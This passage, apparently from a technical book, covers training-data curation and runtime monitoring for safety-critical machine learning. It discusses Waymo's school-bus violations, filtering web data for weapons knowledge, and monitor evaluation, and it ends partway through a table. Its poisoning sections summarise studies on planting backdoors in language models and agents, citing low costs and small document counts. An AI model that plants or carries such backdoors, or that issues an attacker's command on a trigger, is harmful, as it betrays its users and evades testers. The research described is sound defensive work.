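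Active learning doesn't always beat random selection. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a wide range of methods on five models and four datasets for answering questions about pictures, and found that they did no better than random choice. The methods kept selecting questions the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the picture. A more serious weakness for safety is that active learning can miss images that models get wrong with high confidence. If every model classifies a road as empty when a person in a dark coat is standing there, the predictions match and nobody labels the image. Developers should therefore label some randomly chosen images as well, which also gives them an unbiased sample for testing.

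### Rebalancing rare groups

After labelling, some groups will still be small. Developers can give these groups more weight in training, repeat their examples or discard examples from the larger groups. Researchers often test such methods on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 land birds on land but 56 water birds on land, so a model can do well on average by using the background to classify the bird.

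In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first trained a network as usual on all the data. They then retrained only its last layer on a small held-back set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% |
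| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The worst group gained 18 points and the average lost four. That would usually be a good trade for a pedestrian detector, though braking for more false alarms can also cause collisions. The method works only if someone knows which groups matter and labels them. Rebalancing also adds no new information about the rare group. To match the 3,498 land birds on land, a developer would have to repeat each of the rare group's 56 photographs about 62 times, and the network could memorise them.

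### The case for breadth and scale

Many machine-learning researchers would put less effort into listing conditions and more into collecting data from as many sources as possible. Every list omits something, as the stop-sign list omitted snow, and data from millions of sources include conditions that nobody thought to list.

Their best evidence is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both were 76.2% accurate on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP was more accurate than the standard network on sketches of the same objects (60.2% against 25.2%) and on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places (72.3% against 32.6%). OpenAI had not tailored the training set to either of these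 two tests.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP was more robust than earlier models in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. CLIP differed from those models in the size and variety of its training data, its use of captions for training and classifying, and its training method. To separate these factors, they recovered the original captions of over 400,000 ImageNet photographs and used CLIP's method to train a model on the photographs and captions. The model was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy. After further experiments, they concluded that the variety of the data was the main cause and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

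Driving models also improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at Waymo on up to 500,000 hours of driving. As they used more computing, the error in predicting how vehicles and pedestrians would move fell as a power law, as it does for language models. The models also drove better in simulations where their actions affected what happened next, which matters because a model can predict recorded driving well and still drive badly.

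However, a power law brings diminishing returns. If each doubling of the data cuts the error by 10%, halving the error takes between six and seven doublings, or almost 100 times as much data. The average error is also a poor measure of performance in situations as rare as encountering a stopped school bus.

There is also evidence that broad training data helps largely because it includes the test conditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained CLIP models on large web collections after removing drawings, paintings and other renditions. Much of the models' advantage on such images disappeared. Adding sources also does not always help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Quality Not Quantity* that mixing several web datasets tended to give less robustness than using the best one alone.

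### Where the two views conflict

The disagreement is sharpest over data that break a requirement. In the stop-sign example, staff discarded surplus speed-limit signs to make every class the same size. Someone who thinks more data is better would keep them, because the images contain useful information about rain, glare and roads. The Waterbirds result supports keeping them, since the network learned good enough features from unbalanced data and only its last layer needed a balanced set. Developers can often train on all the data and then use a balanced set for the last layer.

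The two sides also compete for money. In *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained driving models on about four million examples from over 30,000 hours of driving. Performance improved as a power law as more data of every kind was added, as the advocates of scale would expect. But a small amount of extra data from a rare type of situation greatly improved performance in that situation. A developer who already knows of a weakness should probably spend the money on data about it, and otherwise on collecting broadly.

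Developers need detailed specifications more for testing than for training. Watching 500,000 hours of driving footage would take 57 years, so nobody can check by watching that it includes enough school buses. A developer can train on the footage without a list of conditions, but showing that the car stops for school buses requires a test with school buses in it.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

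Waymo's experience in Austin, Texas, shows how hard it can be to fix a known but rare failure. Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded 24 violations by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year and mid-January 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

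Waymo explained one cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of no collisions from this fault.

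More photographs of school buses would probably not have kept the Waymo car from moving off too soon, because it had already stopped for the bus. Test data might have prevented the error, because Waymo could have replayed recordings of earlier school-bus stops through the new software in simulation and might have seen the car leave early. Such a test needs whole sequences, since a single image cannot show that a car stopped and then left early.

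Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The district counted five more violations after Waymo reported the update in a letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, but the company refused, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles and required no further changes to them.

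The targeted data collection took place in a four-hour session in early December. The district provided a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo said the purpose was to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". A session like this can include different buses and lights, but very little variation in weather, season or traffic.

Further violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Waymo said in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned, so these violations are not good evidence that the new data failed to help. It is not publicly known whether or when the company trained a model on the recordings.

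The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A better detector might have made the question unnecessary, but a person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others.

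On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. A query is a request for information, not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

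Waymo's safety chief also told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras had recorded more than 7,000 violations by all drivers, so Waymo's share was about 0.3%. But the district's police also found that about 98% of people cited in the first half of the school year were not cited again. Neither figure is enough to compare Waymo's cars with other drivers, which would require knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus.

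Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to a company statement in Blad (2026), *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. If the number is 5,000 a week, then 20 school weeks without a violation would put the rate below about 1 violation in 33,000 encounters, by the rule of three. But many buses may have no camera, so a period without citations is weaker evidence than one without violations. The software may also have changed several times since March.

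Published records of Waymo's school bus incidents do not distinguish between failures to recognise a bus's signals, faults in planning and mistakes by remote assistants. Better training data might reduce the recognition failures. NHTSA's own count of the incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

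## From 2021: Filtering and poisoning of training data taken from the web

Waymo could collect data on school buses because it knew its cars handled them badly, but developers of large language models seldom know in advance what their training data lack. They train on text that programs have copied from the web, and nobody has read more than a tiny part of it. Reading 400 million documents nonstop, at one a minute, would take a person about 760 years. Developers of image models also began using web data on this scale in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP and the non-profit group LAION published the web addresses of about 400 million captioned pictures.

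The dataset requirements in safety standards do not fit such collections well. Engineers can check a stop-sign detector's data against a list of conditions, but a general-purpose model has no operational design domain because its users may ask about anything. Its developers therefore have nothing to measure coverage against. They usually have no specification of what the data should contain and can mostly list only what to leave out. They also don't know most of the people who wrote the pages, some of whom may want the model to misbehave.

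### How a filtering pipeline works

A typical pipeline has four steps.

1. Choose the sources. Developers usually combine a general crawl of the web with smaller collections, such as scientific papers and computer code.
2. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates, which waste computing time and make the model more likely to memorise passages.
3. Score the quality of each page with a small classifier and drop the pages below a threshold. The classifier might, for instance, favour text that would be useful in teaching.
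4. Remove harmful or private material, using a list of words, a classifier or both.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed near-duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training data, and they plan to add filters for individual harms later.

Filtering for quality also affects what a model knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, first trained models on an ordinary web collection, but even the largest did poorly on medical questions. They then switched to a version of the collection that keeps only educational text.

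### Missed harmful pages and lost useful ones

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of those 400 million documents contains dangerous knowledge, and a classifier catches 95% of these (its recall) but wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false-positive rate). It would remove 380,000 harmful documents, miss 20,000 and also remove almost four million harmless ones. Over 90% of the removed documents would be harmless because harmful documents are so rare, which is also why most alarms about rare inputs are false.

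Running every document through a classifier takes a lot of compute, so developers may start with a blocklist, a list of suspicious terms that a program can search for quickly. If the blocklist flags 98% of the harmful documents and 8.4% of all documents, the classifier only has to check that 8.4%, but the blocklist misses 2% of the harmful ones.

| Filter | Harmful documents missed | Useful documents lost |
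|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 20,000 | 4.0 million |
| Blocklist alone | 8,000 | 33.2 million |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 27,600 | 0.3 million |

The last row assumes that the classifier is as accurate on flagged documents as on the rest. It would probably be less accurate, because a harmless page full of biological terms is harder to judge than a recipe.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a slight rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the classifier removes more text can compensate for a poor classifier, but this made their models somewhat worse at everything else.

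Developers also need labelled documents to measure these error rates, but may not have any. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. They had language models write harmful and harmless examples, then used these to compare classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, had the highest F1 score (a combination of recall and precision), at 0.96. A much smaller model they trained for the task scored 0.94.

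Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so one filter used the two models in sequence. A model trained on that filter's output had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ from the artificial examples, which would mean that they misjudged their own filter because of distribution shift.

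Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other subjects. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so this is weak evidence about more capable models.

### Removing dangerous biology

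A stricter filter had a larger effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried to remove text about biology from the training data when the biology was harmless in itself but stood in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Their blocklist had about 6,000 terms, according to a shorter account of the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*. The filter kept documents with fewer than two of these terms. Its strictest version removed all the others, 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version sent some of those others to a classifier for a further check. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

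Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without comparing it to the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss on general tests outside biology.

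They were most interested in what happens after release, when anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and fine-tune it, or train it further on data of their choice. Earlier safeguards trained a finished model to refuse requests or forget information, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could usually undo them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text on the relevant biology.

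Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. Given the summary of a relevant paper, filtered models could answer questions about it well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the paper can also read it without a model. A capable model might still help them understand it, however.

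Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behavioural tendencies. When earlier researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

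### How long the protection lasts

Two studies from 2026 found that filtering has more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmful passage can appear in an otherwise useful page. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

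Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. The token-filtered models learned this about as well as an unfiltered one, or better. The document-filtered model learned it badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

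Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the effect of filtering grew as models increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their main concern was the cost of filtering for a developer who wants one model for the public and another for vetted virologists, and so has to train both. They instead directed each sensitive subject into a separate module that the developer can switch off, so that one training run replaced five. The modules also worked far better than filtering when only some of the sensitive data had labels, as is usual with web data.

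The main contrary result comes from models of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good on other proteins, and the effect was again larger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

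Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not much and argued that the data would be the obstacle. Their fine-tuning data is part of a collection of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Viral protein sequences are mostly public and already sorted, so the obstacle is small there. Whatever developers remove from a public crawl is still on the web, so filtering protects a model only while that material is hard to find and organise again. This matters most for open-weight models, because a company that keeps its weights private can control who fine-tunes them.

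### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to change how a model behaves, whereas filters for dangerous knowledge deal with pages that people wrote for other reasons. Unlike random label errors, an attacker's examples all push the model towards the same behaviour. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

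Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could get altered material into widely used datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar list. They also estimated that an attacker could have put altered text into 6.5% of the articles in an official copy of English Wikipedia. The estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's blocks and limits on editing, so the real figure would be lower.

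The researchers changed 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, without altering any public data. A model trained on the changed copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already exploited the weakness and found none.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. This would protect large models, because even a small percentage of their training data is a lot of text to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more clean data, as developers do, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to plant a backdoor that makes the model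 produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

250 documents were enough for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of the tokens would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Adding clean data is therefore a much weaker protection than it seemed.

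Models easily learn to produce gibberish, and a similar backdoor faded somewhat when the researchers continued training on clean data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. They ran each agent 32 times on every test prompt containing the trigger. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once for 93% of these prompts, and the smallest for 13%.

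Counting an agent as compromised if it issues the command at least once in 32 tries makes a rare behaviour look common. An agent with an independent 8% chance on each try would be counted 93% of the time. Still, an attacker may need only one success. With a different kind of trigger, the largest agent's rate was about 10%. The largest model still issued the command occasionally when the poison made up only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used.

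Clean post-training can sometimes disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on people's preferences between answers disabled a backdoor that researchers had planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training barely affected the agents, whose rate went from 92% to 91%, possibly because the first backdoor concerned refusing harmful requests, which preference training teaches directly, while the clean data for the agents probably never included the trigger. Developers can't rely on post-training to remove a backdoor they don't know about. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how to remove one effectively from a deployed model.

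### Defences and their gaps

Provenance records list where each document came from, when it was collected and which version was used. If one page turns out to be malicious, developers can find everything else from the same source. But a page can be malicious even if its record is accurate. Deleting the page from the corpus also doesn't remove its effect on models already trained on it, so the developers may have to retrain them.

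A content hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the people who compile an image list publish a hash for each picture, users can reject pictures that have changed since. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now include these hashes. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also break the match. In one collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. The looser fingerprints that developers use to find near-duplicates would still match a resized picture, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. Neither method helps if the content was already malicious when it was first collected.

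For sites that anyone can edit, Carlini and colleagues suggest waiting before finalising a copy of the site, so that malicious edits can be undone first. Wikipedia's editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. A delay does little against edits that look correct to a human reader. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators to undo changes.

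Developers can also limit how much they take from any one source. A percentage limit is nearly useless if a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a site limited to 0.01% could still contribute 26 million tokens, about 60 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contain. A stricter rule would accept a claim or a caption only if it appears on several independent sites. An attacker would then need to control more sites, but the rule would also discard useful pages that have no equivalent elsewhere.

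Tests after training are the last chance to find a backdoor before release, but ordinary tests are poor at finding one. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general tests before post-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. As agents, they issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries on prompts without the trigger. The rule of three can't bound the failure rate on prompts that contain the trigger, however many ordinary prompts an agent passes, and testers who don't know the trigger don't know which phrases to try.

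## From 2022: Runtime monitors are judged by the failures they catch

A runtime monitor may stop wrong outputs caused by faults that tests before release missed. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should score a monitor on how many of the model's errors it catches. Many researchers had built monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs and scored them on how well they did that.

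### Right about unfamiliar inputs, wrong about familiar ones

Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. Any other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS). Retraining a model changes its scope, but whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) does not depend on the model. Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore reject OOD inputs that the model gets right and accept in-distribution inputs that it gets wrong.

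| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Accepts a right answer | Accepts an error |
| Unfamiliar input | Rejects a right answer | Rejects an error |

It is also unclear when an input becomes unfamiliar. One network classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the researchers brightened the photographs by a factor of two, and to 37.9% at a factor of four. Researchers can use the labels to count the network's errors at each factor, even though they can't say at which factor the photographs stop belonging to the training distribution.

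Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two network designs, to see how much the distinction matters. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

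In deployment, an OOD detector could catch a far smaller share of errors, because the share depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a model is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If half the images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1 in 1,000 images shows a new class, it catches less than 2%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on how they were scored. Box abstraction, which rejects an input if the network's internal values fall outside the ranges seen in training, caught the largest share of model errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. A team that chose its monitor from published OOD scores could easily pick one that catches fewer errors.

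Scoring on errors also has a weakness, because it needs labelled examples of inputs where the model fails, and developers don't have those for conditions they haven't thought of. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in the test, but this helps only with the kinds of images that someone has collected.

### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address and the information they use.

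| Monitor | Looks for | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Conditions outside the operational design domain | Sensor readings such as position and speed, and sometimes the input |
| OOD monitor | Inputs unlike the training data | The input, before the model processes it |
| OMS monitor | Signs that the model is making an error | The model's internal values or outputs |

An ODD monitor mostly follows explicit rules, so engineers can verify it much as they verify other software. Developers usually fit the other two kinds to data. This scheme classes the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and box detectors as OMS monitors, although their inventors mostly presented them as OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues reason that an unusual internal value could come from an unusual input or from the model mishandling an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

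The definitions of these terms are not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses "out-of-model-scope", but for inputs that do not activate the internal features that the model's answers normally depend on. By that definition, an input could be out of scope even if the model answers correctly.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

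A monitor that rejects everything lets no errors through, so a fair score has to include what it costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Let S be a score for how safe everything that follows an output is, and M a score for how well the system carries out its task. Averaged over the inputs in use:

Safety gain = E[S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)]

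Residual hazard = E[S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)]

Availability cost = E[M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)]

In the simplest version, every accepted error is equally dangerous and every rejected right answer is equally costly. For n test inputs, the measures are then

Safety gain = errors rejected / n

Residual hazard = errors accepted / n

Availability cost = right answers rejected / n

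Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. If a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images and a monitor rejects 30 of those along with 100 that the model got right, the safety gain is 3%, the residual hazard 2% and the availability cost 10%.

The simple version can be badly misleading about the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars in front of a car that brakes when its detector registers a pedestrian. They added faults such as smoke and glare to the camera images, and gave the car a monitor that stopped it if the contrast was too low or detections changed implausibly between frames.

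| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, image by image | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

On individual images, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little downside. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. That loss is partly due to the set-up, because the car never restarted after the monitor stopped it, but a real car that stopped in traffic at every false alarm would not be usable either.

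Stopping is usually safe for a car in a city, but Guerin and colleagues also give the example of a drone that has to make an emergency landing and picks a site from its camera image. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good site can therefore put people in danger, and on some images the monitor made the outcome worse. *RESCUE* (2026), on robot monitors, proposes judging each monitor together with the action it triggers, because an alarm is useful only if it comes while that action can still help.

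### Finding the runway

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in images taken during landing. They first wrote down an operational design domain, which required the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and descending at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with similar limits on its sideways position and tilt. The runway had to be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

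The training images came from LARD, a public dataset made with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 images (about 64%) that met the limits on position and tilt. To prevent leakage, they split these by runway into 6,410 training images of 22 runways and 1,458 validation images of five others. The test set had 2,212 images of another 79 runways, including some images from outside the domain.

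The detector was a small network, YOLOv5-n. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. By this count, it was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. (The published recall of 78.1% implies at least 21.9%, since every image contains one runway, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

The researchers kept the monitors simple:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the stated limits. It could not check the weather, because the dataset doesn't record it.
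- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and quantity of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.
- The OMS monitor was a box abstraction, fitted to the network's values for correctly detected runways.

The last column below follows from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
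|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three accepted, only slightly better than the 20.2% without any monitor.

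Most of the improvement came from the OMS monitor, which rejected 11% of the images and caught 20% of the errors. The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images and caught 20% of the errors, so it did little better than chance. Adding it to the other two raised the availability cost from 20.3% to 31.1% without making predictions on the accepted images any more reliable.

The ODD monitor also did little better than chance, but this is less serious because the monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions for which its developers have evidence. If an aircraft is outside those conditions, the monitor should reject the image even if the detector happens to find the runway.

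### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruption did not change the recorded positions. These are four of the 15 results:

| Corruption | Detector's errors | OOD monitor: safety gain | OOD monitor: availability cost | OMS monitor: safety gain | OMS monitor: availability cost |
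|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Heaviest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under defocus blur and noise, but only because it rejected every image. That is sensible with noise this heavy, because the detector was nearly always wrong. In the heaviest fog, the detector was still right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of those. Frosted blur harmed the detector nearly as much as defocus blur but changed the four measured properties less, and the monitor missed most of the errors.

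Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable on corrupted images because such conditions are rare. Fog is also outside the stated domain, so by rejecting foggy images the monitor was enforcing a limit that the ODD monitor had no data to check. But fog at an airport affects every arriving aircraft, so all of them would lose the system at the same time, when their pilots can see least.

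### A system that has to keep working

Rejecting an image prevents the system from using a wrong answer but does not supply the right one. At a typical airliner's approach speed, the last three nautical miles take about 80 seconds. If the monitors reject two images in five, the aircraft needs another source of position for much of that time, such as radio guidance or a pilot who can see the runway. The system could cover brief gaps by carrying the last position forward, but many gaps will probably be longer, because an aircraft outside the stated limits in one image tends to be outside them in the next.

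With a good fallback, a high availability cost makes the system less useful but not unsafe. Without one, the crew would have to abandon the approach, which uses fuel and creates other risks. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they measured is too low for safety-critical use.

Without a better detector, monitors would have to improve enormously. Even a monitor that never raised a false alarm would need to catch 96% of this detector's errors for only 1% of accepted images to be wrong. Improving the detector first would probably be easier, since it was trained on only 22 runways.

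The experiment is a demonstration, and its exact figures will not carry over to a real aircraft. All the images are synthetic, because the researchers left out LARD's real footage to avoid adapting the detector to it. The four image properties are a crude test of unfamiliarity, and better OOD monitors exist. The accuracy threshold was also strict, since a box counted as right only if its overlap with the correct one (intersection over union) was at least 0.7, where 0.5 is usual. A box of the right size shifted left by a fifth of its width scores 0.67 and counts as an error, just like a missed runway. Some of the 20.2% may therefore be harmless, although a system that calculates its position from the box needs precision.

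### Can safety rest on the monitor?

If nobody can verify a learned component, engineers could treat it as an untrusted black box and put their effort into checking it from outside while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for this in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, and where possible they would run the checks with conventional software that engineers fully understand. A geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, is a good example of such a check because it needs only a position and a map. The Tempe crash also supports their case, because Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off, avoided the pedestrian in most simulations.

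A guard also seems to greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a car is safe. Suppose a car may have at most one accident per million kilometres. By the rule of three, showing this directly takes three million kilometres without an accident. The car also meets this target if the learned driver creates at most one dangerous situation per 10,000 kilometres and the guard resolves at least 99% of them. Testing the driver then takes 30,000 kilometres without a dangerous situation, and testing the guard takes about 300 staged emergencies without a failure.

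In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution illusory because the guard's success rate depends on which dangerous situations the driver creates. They trained the driver of a simulated car by trial and error and saved five versions during training. The guard was a conventional program that braked when a laser scanner detected an obstacle too close ahead. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios. The results below compare the second and fifth versions with twice the usual number of other vehicles.

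| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the guard | 0.69 | 0.51 |
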